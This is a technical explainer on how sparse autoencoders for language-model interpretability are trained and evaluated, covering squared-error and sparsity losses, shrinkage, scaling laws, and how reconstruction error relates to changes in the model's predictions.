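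These formulas depend only on the SAE and the activation, not on the language model's later layers or predictions, which makes each step fast. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, or about 91,000 tokens per second. But because the formulas leave out the later layers and predictions, the gradient contains no information about how the model uses the activation. In the earlier example, an SAE that loses the singular–plural coordinate gets only a weak signal to recover it, because the coordinate is small.

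### Squared error as a Gaussian likelihood

Squared error also has a statistical justification. Suppose each activation is a sparse sum of directions plus random noise, and the noise in each coordinate comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The probability density of observing x, given the code z, is then proportional to

exp(−‖x − x̂‖² ÷ 2s²)

If the activation x is modelled as the reconstruction x̂ plus Gaussian noise with fixed variance s² in each dimension, the negative log-likelihood of x is ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ 2s² plus a constant. Minimising squared error therefore chooses the reconstruction that makes the observed activation most probable. Vafaii and colleagues write classical sparse coding in this form, with s = 1.

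The argument assumes that the noise has the same size in every direction and on every token, and that noise in one coordinate tells you nothing about noise in another. If coordinate m has its own variance sₘ², the likelihood instead calls for dividing each squared error by that variance:

(x₁ − x̂₁)² ÷ s₁² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² ÷ s₂² + …

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in one coordinate and 0.1 in another, and the reconstruction is off by 1 in both. Plain squared error counts both errors as 1. The corrected loss divides each squared error by the noise variance, so the first error, a tenth of a standard deviation, adds 0.01, and the second, ten standard deviations, adds 100. But this loss reflects only how noisy a coordinate is, and a noisy coordinate may still matter to later layers.

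Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, learns a separate noise variance for each coordinate. With 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing the others, while BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.748. But BeFOND also replaces the encoder with repeated small corrections to the code and updates the decoder differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise model contributed to the higher score.

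### What the savings add up to

Because the loss needs only activations, a lab can run the language model over its training text once, stop each forward pass at the layer it wants to study, and save the results. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope. The activations for 8 billion tokens at a single location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. The researchers calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

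Stored activations can also be shuffled. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and tend to have related activations, so a batch of consecutive tokens is less varied than a random one. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much more, but did not test this.

Researchers usually train several SAEs on the same layer to compare levels of sparsity, and reusing the same files for all of them gives the largest saving. Reading those files becomes the next bottleneck. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires more than a gibibyte per second, so Lieberum and colleagues built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs.

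Storing activations on disk isn't the best choice for everyone. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, reports that a token's activation takes 4,096 times as much space as its text, about 8,000 bytes instead of 2. *Llama Scope* generated activations during training instead. The language model fills a buffer with activations, and the SAEs draw from it in random order. When half the activations have been used, the model refills the buffer and the contents are shuffled again. This avoids disk storage and keeps most of the benefit of shuffling, but training another SAE later requires running the model again.

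The alternative is to train through the model's output. The researcher splices in the reconstruction and penalises the change in the model's predictions, usually measured by KL divergence. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated how much more this costs for six SAEs at a model's middle layer:

| Source of extra cost | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two forward passes and a backward pass instead of one forward pass | 4 |
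| Each pass runs the whole model instead of stopping halfway | 2 |
| Each of the six SAEs needs its own passes | 6 |
| Total | 48 |

Squared error needs half a forward pass per token, shared by all six SAEs, while training through the output needs the equivalent of four full passes per token for each SAE, or 24 in all.

Karvonen gives 48 as an upper limit for the ratio, and a careful implementation could reduce it to about 24. It can start the spliced pass at the middle layer, stop the backward pass there, and skip the gradients for the model's own weights, which don't change. This reduces the compute to roughly two full passes per SAE.

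The count also leaves out the compute for updating the SAE, which is about the same either way. In Karvonen's experiments, which used neither early stopping nor shared activations, training on squared error for the first 95% of tokens and through the output for the last 5% took about half as long as training through the output for all of them. He expects savings above 90% for larger models or when several SAEs share activations.

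Training through the output also rules out shuffling individual activations, because later layers need the other tokens of the same passage.

### Why squared error needs a sparsity rule

An SAE trained on squared error alone can reach zero error without finding anything interesting. For example, a ReLU SAE with 1,024 latents can reconstruct any 512-coordinate activation exactly by using two latents per coordinate, one pointing in the positive direction and one in the negative. If a coordinate is 3, its positive latent is 3 and its negative latent is 0; if it is −3, the values are swapped. The dictionary is just the original axes listed twice, and about 512 latents are active on every token. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial in this way as the number of active latents approaches the number of coordinates.

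Early SAEs used an L1 penalty instead of the more obvious L0 penalty because L0 has no useful gradient. L0 counts the active latents, and that count doesn't change when one latent's value moves from 2 to 1.9. The L1 penalty falls steadily as each value falls, so gradient descent can reduce it.

An SAE can lower this penalty just by rescaling. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and, in the penalty, multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction. The team considered this its most important change to the original recipe.

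### How the L1 penalty shrinks latents

The L1 penalty also makes the latents too small. Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and one latent with the right direction represents it with value z. The loss is

(a − z)² + λz

Setting its derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, to zero gives

z = a − λ/2

With a = 2 and λ = 1, training sets the latent to 1.5 instead of the correct value of 2, because 2 has a loss of 0 + 2 = 2 and 1.5 has a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The penalty subtracts the same amount whatever the feature's strength. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its value, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature weaker than 0.5 is reduced to 0.

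Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. They averaged the squared error over the model's 512 coordinates, so their coefficient of 0.002 acts like a λ of about 1.02. In the one-latent calculation, that subtracts about 0.51 from each latent. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the activations.

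They then froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, and retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the penalty. The squared error fell by about 9%, and the damage from splicing, measured by the model's perplexity, fell by 24%. Adjusting only the scaling factors and an offset reduced the error by 6% and the damage by 16%. Latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, although the simple derivation predicts that a feature's frequency makes no difference.

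Correcting the latents' values afterward doesn't fully undo the harm from penalizing their size. Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's active latents fixed and recomputed the values that gave the lowest error. The values in ReLU SAEs rose on average, as expected if they had been shrunk, but the error stayed higher than in TopK SAEs. The penalty can also affect which latents fire and which directions the SAE learns.

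### Three ways around shrinkage

Newer designs use separate calculations to determine whether a latent is active and to estimate its value. One example is the Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Its L1 penalty applies only to the first calculation, the gate, so the penalty no longer pushes the value down. The two calculations share their weights except for a scale and an offset per latent, so separating them adds few parameters.

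Gated SAEs produced reconstructions of about the right length, and in typical settings they needed half as many active latents for a comparable effect on the model's predictions. Each training step takes 50% more compute because a second reconstruction trains the gate. Total training time usually increases by much less because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues found, much of it is spent generating activations or reading them from disk.

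TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so its main training loss is squared error alone. In the example above, a latent that TopK keeps can therefore have an activation of 2.

JumpReLU SAEs return to penalising L0, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. With λ = 1 and a feature of strength a = 2, the latent takes the value 2, because the total loss is then 1, compared with 4 if the latent were off. For a feature of strength 0.5, the loss would be 1 with the latent on and 0.25 with it off, so it stays off.

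The threshold that decides whether a latent is on also lacks a useful gradient, because raising it slightly changes nothing for most tokens. Over a large dataset, though, a slight increase switches off the few latents whose values lie just above the threshold, which slightly raises the average error and slightly lowers the average L0. In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from the values within a narrow window around the threshold, using a technique called a straight-through estimator. Training raises the threshold if the reduction in L0 outweighs the extra error and lowers it otherwise. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, so the other parameters train on squared error alone.

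### The loss as a guide

A loss that takes little compute and falls smoothly also helps researchers choose how to train. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it had no gold-standard way to judge a dictionary, but had found the training loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty, to be "a useful proxy". The team could therefore treat SAE training as a standard machine learning problem. Using a four-layer transformer, it varied the numbers of latents and training steps, whose product largely determines the compute, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. When revising its training recipe, the team generally favoured changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that made training simpler at about the same loss.

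Losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, so the team chose the coefficient by how useful the resulting latents were. They continued to inspect latents by hand because the link between loss and usefulness was imperfect and might not hold at larger scale. They also said that their work on the recipe had aimed only to lower the loss and had not addressed the problem that the loss wasn't what they ultimately cared about.

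Two months later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published more detailed scaling laws. For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, they fitted the normalised error with a formula in the number of latents n and the number active per token k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on n, so adding latents can't reduce it. For a fixed k, the first term is a power law in n, so each doubling of n lowers it by the same percentage, about 11% with 32 active latents and about 14% with 128. Extra latents therefore help more when more of them can be active. At k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million.

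Laws like this let a lab settle many choices on small runs before a large one. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the latents took about 57% more tokens. The largest learning rate that worked fell in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the latents halved it. Gao and colleagues tuned learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated to larger ones. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at the same k.

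Gao and colleagues were uneasy about using error to choose the size of an SAE, and called training for the lowest error per unit of compute "arguably unprincipled". Prediction loss is a natural target for a language model because people mostly want its predictions, but people train an SAE for its latents and have little use for the reconstructions, since they already have the original activations. Gao and colleagues therefore judged their SAEs on several other tests as well.

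### What current practice has kept

Since then, developers have changed the sparsity rule much more than the reconstruction loss. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed activation function with one whose shape the SAE learns, but they still minimise squared error plus a sparsity term. They add 20 parameters to an existing SAE and retrain it at the same L0, which lowers the reconstruction error. A run takes 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

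BeFOND departs further from the usual design, but its loss still includes a squared error weighted by the learned noise. Vafaii and colleagues compare methods mainly by how well each recovers known features from synthetic data, detects concepts and changes one attribute at a time. They do not treat a low error as enough to show that the latents are useful.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's largest recent release, also keeps squared error, JumpReLU, and the shuffling and rescaling methods of the first Gemma Scope. The main change to the loss is that the L0 penalty now grows with the squared distance from a target number of active latents. If the target is 50, the penalty is zero at 50 and rises on either side, so developers can choose a sparsity level directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. A further penalty discourages latents that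 fire on a large share of tokens.

McDougall and colleagues also train through the model's output, but only for "a select few" of their SAEs and only in a short final stage that combines KL divergence with squared error.

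## Does a small error leave the model's predictions unchanged?

Squared error doesn't account for later layers, so researchers have to test separately whether an SAE preserves the model's predictions. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If the original model gives that token a probability of 0.5 and the spliced model gives it 0.4, the loss at that position rises from 0.69 to 0.92. The average rise over many tokens is the cross-entropy increase.

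This score ignores what happens to all the other tokens. Suppose the original model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first candidate is the right one, the cross-entropy hasn't changed, although the two models disagree sharply about the rest. KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

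Here p(v) is the original probability of token v, q(v) is the spliced probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the example, the sum is about 0.42. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers this measure because it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. One reader replied that shifts in probability among the wrong tokens may be noise that an SAE need not explain, but agreed that a change in how a model is confidently wrong could be worth explaining.

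Cross-entropy can fall after splicing. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a drop of 0.197. Its method uses the true next token to choose which layer to work on, which might have leaked the answer, but the loss still fell by 0.206 when the method used the model's own top prediction instead. If a model's probabilities exactly matched the real frequencies of the next token, the average increase in cross-entropy would equal the average KL divergence, and no splice could lower the loss on average. Real models' probabilities don't match exactly, so a distorted activation can happen to improve their predictions. The KL divergence would still be above zero, because the predictions have changed.

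### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

It is hard to tell whether a cross-entropy increase of 0.1 is large, so many papers put it on a scale from 0% to 100%. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the usual formula:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_splice) ÷ (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the original model's loss, L_splice is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 100% means that using the reconstruction did not change the loss, and 0% means that it gave the same loss as using zeros.

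Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so L_zero is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the spliced loss is 2.18. Loss recovered is then 9.82/10, or 98.2%.

That is the score Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 for their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 (the three losses above are invented). They considered the score misleading and proposed measuring how much pretraining compute would produce a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. By this measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Language models improve slowly as compute grows, so a rise in loss that is tiny compared with the rise from replacing the activations with zeros can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

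A less extreme baseline helps a little. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activation with the mean activation instead of zeros, so an SAE that only reproduces the average scores zero. It also reports KL divergence. In the invented example, if substituting the mean gave a loss of 8, the score would drop only from 98.2% to 97%.

Readers also have to check which formula a paper uses. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports 2 − L_splice/L_orig, which leaves out the loss when the activation is destroyed. Under this formula, the same splice would score 91%, and a splice that more than doubled the loss would score below zero.

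### Why errors of equal length differ in effect

As the singular–plural example showed, the effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its length. A short calculation shows how.

Before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes a score for each token, called a logit. Let δ(v) be the amount by which splicing changes the logit of token v. The spliced probability q(v) is then p(v) exp(δ(v)), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

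KL = ln(Σ p(v) exp(δ(v))) − Σ p(v) δ(v)

When the changes are small, this is approximately half the variance of δ across tokens, with each token weighted by its original probability. It is therefore zero if every logit rises by the same amount, and it grows as the logits of likely tokens shift relative to one another.

The next step is to relate the logits to the SAE error e. For a small error, the logit changes are approximately Je (the sign of e makes no difference here), where the matrix J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation. Substituting this into the variance gives

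KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

KL is zero when e is zero and is never negative, so its slope there is zero and there is no term proportional to e. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) derive the same matrix F in *The Geometric Wall* and point out that SAE training measures distance without it, but they do not compute F for a real model.

Squared error is eᵀe, which amounts to assuming that the model is equally sensitive in every direction. Take a two-coordinate activation with F = diag(4, 0.01), so the model is 400 times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second. An error of length 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL divergence of

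½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02

and the same error along the second axis gives

½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005

The squared error is 0.01 in both cases. An error along the second axis would need a length of 2, and so a squared error of 4, to do as much damage as an error of 0.1 along the first.

*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that squared error ranks all errors in a model's weights correctly if and only if F is a multiple of the identity matrix on the errors that actually occur. The same algebra applies to an SAE's reconstruction errors, so uneven sensitivity in directions where the SAE never errs does not affect the ranking.

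Two SAEs with the same error and sparsity can still affect later layers differently. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both use one latent per token and have a total squared error of 0.25, but a later layer that reads only the second coordinate gets the right values from the first SAE and a wrong one from the second. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such pairs of SAEs exist with equal error, equal L0 and the same decoder.

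When the error is small, replacing x with x̂ changes the cross-entropy loss on a given token by approximately g·(x̂ − x), where g is the gradient of that loss at x. This change can be positive or negative, so changes on different tokens can cancel in the average, unlike KL divergences, which are never negative.

The formula for KL holds only for small errors, and SAE errors may not be small enough. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the KL rose immediately. Real activations seem to sit on plateaus where disturbances have little effect on the model's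 output, perhaps because later layers filter out the interference that superposition causes. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that beyond the plateau, KL in GPT-2 grows roughly linearly with the size of the error rather than with its square.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents have no such plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry imitate those of real activations. The model's output therefore depends on something about how real activations combine their latents that a list of latents and typical values leaves out.

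### Gurnee's experiment

None of this shows that SAE errors fall in sensitive directions. Gurnee tested that on GPT-2 small, using residual-stream SAEs with 32 times as many latents as the activation has coordinates and 2 million tokens of text, split into 16,000 passages of 128 tokens. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its SAE reconstruction and picked a random point at the same distance from the activation. Both points have the same squared error, so the reconstruction term of the training loss is the same for both. Gurnee then replaced the activation with each point in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

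At every layer, the reconstruction degraded the model's predictions more than the random point did. Its average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and its average cross-entropy increase was 2 to 4 times as large. The whole distribution of KL values had shifted upward, so the higher averages were not due to only a few extreme tokens.

Gurnee then tested whether the length of the reconstructions explained the result, since these SAEs used an L1 penalty, which makes reconstructions too short. Shortening the original activation to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, gave a KL divergence of almost zero. Lengthening the reconstruction to match the original activation made the results slightly worse. The damage therefore came from the reconstruction's direction. The L1 penalty could still be partly responsible, because it shrinks weak latents proportionally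 more. This also changes the reconstruction's direction, which rescaling the whole vector can't correct. One reply proposed repeating the test on SAEs with a separate correction for each latent.

Another possibility was that errors build up across a passage. Splicing replaces every token's activation, and the SAE's errors on neighbouring tokens may be similar, while random errors are independent. Gurnee therefore replaced only token 32 in each passage and followed the predictions for the next 16 tokens. All the KL values were lower, but the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random point's at token 32 and the next token, with one exception in layer 11.

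The gap varied a lot from token to token. For each of several tokens in layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random points and compared their KL values with the reconstruction's. Some reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random point, and others had a far higher one. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

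SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers did better. Their KL divergences were 0.9 to 1.7 times those of random points, so in some cases the reconstruction changed the model's predictions slightly less than a random point did. Length also explained more of the difference for these SAEs. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect, because an attention output is one layer's contribution, while the residual stream carries the sum of everything before it.

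Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that driving squared error down further might not make them more faithful.

### Was random noise a fair comparison?

Gurnee also raised the main objection. A random direction in GPT-2 small spreads its length evenly over 768 dimensions, and most of them may have little effect on the model's output. Suppose F is 4 in 8 dimensions and 0.01 in the other 760. The average sensitivity is then about 0.05, and this average determines the expected KL for random noise. An error confined to the 8 sensitive dimensions would produce about 78 times as much KL as random noise of the same length. If activations vary mainly in those dimensions, an SAE's errors will mostly lie there too, because there is little variation elsewhere to reconstruct incorrectly.

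One reader took the result as tentative evidence for SAEs. The reader argued that if later layers read the activation along feature directions and treat small values as zero, the model would filter out random noise, because it changes each reading only slightly. An SAE that found the right directions but got some of the strengths wrong would concentrate its error on a few readings, so more of it would get through. Gurnee answered that if this were right, nearly every reconstruction should be far worse than random noise, and many were not. A second reader suggested that SAEs might omit some features, which Gurnee thought likely.

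Lee and Heimersheim reran the experiment with noise that resembles the differences between real activations. One version is the difference between two real activations from unrelated text, rescaled to the length of the SAE error. The other is computed the same way from two artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. Both kinds of noise are larger in directions where activations vary more.

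They avoided using the original activation as one of the two. Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier experiments had moved each activation towards another, which partly subtracts the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction alone makes a perturbation more harmful. Heimersheim has since noted in the earlier report that this effect may explain much of its finding that some directions are unusually sensitive.

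Lee and Heimersheim got the same result as Gurnee when they used isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Most of the gap disappeared when they used covariance-matched noise. At layer 6, SAEs at several levels of sparsity had nearly the same average KL divergence as this noise. At other layers, the reconstruction was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the noise, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

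So the errors of these SAEs are not unusually destructive, contrary to what Gurnee's title suggests. But they do as much damage as before, since only the comparison has changed. In the new experiment, errors of equal length again had very different effects depending on their direction, which confirms the calculation with F. An SAE whose errors do about as much harm as realistic noise of the same size has not learned to put them in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions.

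All of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small. One reader partly repeated Gurnee's test on attention and MLP outputs in the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching cosine similarity instead of distance. In GPT-2's first attention layer, random noise had a very large effect, contrary to Gurnee's result. Zaher and colleagues still cite the several-fold gap in 2026 as a sign of trouble with SAEs, but that gap was measured against isotropic noise.

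### Do models respond more to latents than to other directions?

If squared error is a reasonable stand-in, the directions an SAE learns by minimizing it should affect the model's predictions. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in April 2024 on a four-layer transformer, with an SAE trained on the residual stream after the third layer. For each latent, Lindsey took tokens on which it was active, set its value to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's loss rose. For comparison, Lindsey made changes of the same size in other directions. Because the model may hardly use random directions, Lindsey also added a stronger control. Changing the latents affected the loss significantly more than chance would predict. Lindsey called them "high-leverage 'levers'" on the model's output but stressed that the results were preliminary.

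This is evidence for the proxy, since the SAE learned those directions without information about later layers. Its strength depends on the controls, as with Gurnee's experiment. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along latents that were inactive in the passage. Every set of latents they tested had more effect than isotropic noise. Compared with covariance-matched noise, some had more effect and others less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from sparser SAEs had more effect, but Lee warns in a longer write-up that they may just lie closer to the principal components along which activations vary most. Setting an active latent to zero also subtracts part of the original activation, which may be one reason Lindsey found it more harmful than doubling the latent.

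Results on newer models are less favourable. *Finding features in transformers*, a later research update, covers Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The experimenters rotated activations at an early layer and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved. They compared three kinds of direction:

- SAE latents, mostly the ten most active on each prompt
- differences between activations on randomly chosen web text
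- contrastive directions, such as the average difference between thirty prompts in English and the same prompts in Mandarin

The contrastive directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the random differences or the latents did, and the latents behaved like the random differences in most cases. On Gemma, the experimenters found the same pattern when they measured KL divergence instead. In Qwen, rotating English activations by about 20° towards Mandarin was enough to make about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

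The update presents this as evidence against SAEs finding the features a model computes with. That may be right, but the comparison is not entirely even, because the difference between English and Mandarin prompts may combine many features, while each latent was tested alone. The experiment also tested the dictionary's directions, not the SAE error, so it doesn't show whether reconstructions from newer SAEs do more damage than realistic noise.

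### When squared error does track behaviour

The best evidence for squared error comes from comparing SAEs of the same design. Gao and colleagues kept L0 fixed, varied only the number of latents, and plotted reconstruction error against two measures of how much splicing damages predictions, KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy. Both followed a clean power law in the error, so a given percentage drop in error came with a fixed percentage drop in each measure.

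The formula with F suggests why. If a larger dictionary makes errors smaller without changing how they are spread across directions, then eᵀFe shrinks in proportion to eᵀe. The relation can break when the spread changes, and it did break in some of Gao and colleagues' experiments. At an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs increased the model's loss less than other designs with the same squared error. When they let a trained TopK SAE use many more latents per token than in training, the squared error got much worse, but the model's loss worsened less than the error would suggest. The clearest exceptions are SAEs trained on KL divergence, which generally have a high squared error but a low KL.

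In Anthropic's small models, normalised error and loss recovered also rank autoencoders of a single design the same way, even when L0 changes. In the four-layer model's residual stream, loss recovered fell from 95.7% to 90.4% and then 83.9% as normalised error rose from 9.5% to 16.3% and then 25.5%. The rankings also agree for the two sets of MLP activations the team tested.

Reconstruction error is a much riskier basis for comparing SAEs across language models. *Your SAE looks solved* describes TopK SAEs for the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, each trained on 10 million tokens. With 8 active latents, explained variance was 81% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, yet splicing in the reconstructions raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger one's by 76%. The larger model had both higher explained variance and a greater increase in loss at all six sparsity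 levels, from 8 to 256 active latents.

Most of the apparent improvement came from dividing the error by a much larger variance. The total squared error per token rose from 44 in the smaller model to 161 in the larger one, but the variance of the activations rose from 227 to 4,131. Cosine similarity and relative error, which don't divide by that variance, were both worse for the larger model's reconstructions, as was the loss.

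The difference in damage between the two models is uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap at 8 latents, and many of the larger SAE's latents had never fired, a sign of too little training. When the same author trained SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens, the order reversed, with splicing raising the loss by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger. Within a single model, longer training improved both measures. With five times as many training tokens, the 8-latent SAE on Pythia-70M explained 86% of the variance instead of 81%, and splicing it in raised the loss by 33% instead of 66%.

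## What is in the part that is not reconstructed?

Larger dictionaries and longer training both lower the reconstruction error, but OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 activations suggests that no number of latents would eliminate it.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted includes an error term that adding latents can't reduce. This term is 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. With 32 active latents out of 16.8 million, the formula predicts a total error of 0.30, two-thirds of which comes from this term. Halving the remaining third would take about 71 times as many latents, or 1.2 billion.

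Gao and colleagues were initially unsure that such a term should exist, but their fits were substantially better with it. They suggested that activations contain some structure of a different kind or, at the extreme, plain noise. According to Zaher and colleagues, Gao and colleagues tested the idea by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 coordinates, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the number of latents cut the error by about 3% on the random vectors, compared with about 16% on GPT-2 small's activations. If real activations were partly noise, the error would fall quickly at first and then level off.

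The error floor is an extrapolation, though, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries, because a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation would have no error. It describes dictionaries of the sizes people can train, and it could come from noise, from features too rare for the SAE to have learned, or from structure that a short sum of directions can't express.

### Predicting the error from the activation

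Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to tell these apart by measuring how much of the SAE error a linear function of the activation can predict. Suppose an SAE copies the first two coordinates of every activation and outputs 0 for the third. The activation (3, −1, 2) then has the error (0, 0, 2), and a matrix that copies the third coordinate predicts the error perfectly on every token. If the SAE instead rounds all three coordinates to the nearest whole number, no linear function can match the error, because as a coordinate increases, its error rises to 0.5, jumps to −0.5 and rises again.

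They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and scored it on the rest. For the error vector e, they looked for the matrix B and offset c that make

e ≈ Bx + c

as accurate as possible. This explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents and for SAEs with more latents active.

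Shrinkage alone does not explain the predicted error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If B only corrected for that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, but its cosine with x was about 0.5.

A separate regression predicted the squared length of the error, a single number per token, and explained 70% to 95% of its variance in most layers, but less in the first and last few. Token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss were much poorer predictors, except in the earliest layers, where token identity was the best.

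Missing features could explain why a linear function can predict a squared length, which is otherwise odd. Suppose an SAE has missed two features with perpendicular unit directions u₁ and u₂, which have strengths 3 and 2 whenever they are present. The squared error is then 9, 4, 13 or 0, depending on which are present. If the features the SAE did learn are perpendicular to these two, the dot product of x with 3u₁ + 2u₂ gives the same four numbers. The result doesn't prove that features are missing, because a linear function could also predict the error if the model represented something like "this is code" along one direction and the SAE happened to do worse on code.

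### A part that stays the same size

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx + c, the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error was about the same size at every dictionary width when L0 was fixed. Wider SAEs had less total error, but a smaller share of it was linear. As an invented example, one SAE might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, with half of that error linear, while a wider SAE might leave 20% unexplained, with a quarter of that error linear. The nonlinear error would be 15% of the variance in both.

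The nonlinear error did shrink when more latents were active. In other layers it also shrank somewhat with width, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. Engels and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error. The curve levelled off above the nonlinear error, so if the trend continues, even a very wide SAE would have some linear error left.

The pattern also holds for individual tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's errors well, so the two SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

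### Missing features or mistakes?

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of three things:

- features the SAE has not learned
- a dense component of the activation, such as noise, that no sparse sum can capture
- mistakes the SAE introduces in the features it has learned, such as wrong strengths or slightly wrong directions

They propose that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's mistakes. To check the method, they treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, as if they were activations. They passed these through the SAE again and removed some latents to imitate unlearned features. They also added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes.

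The method distinguished the two kinds of noise. Its estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise and 0.10 with the output noise. Its estimate of the mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and 0.14 with the input noise.

The same check failed on sums of random directions. Engels and colleagues drew 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 active at a time, and removed some as before. The part that the regression could not explain should have stayed constant, but it changed with the number removed, even with no noise. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that SAE latents have.

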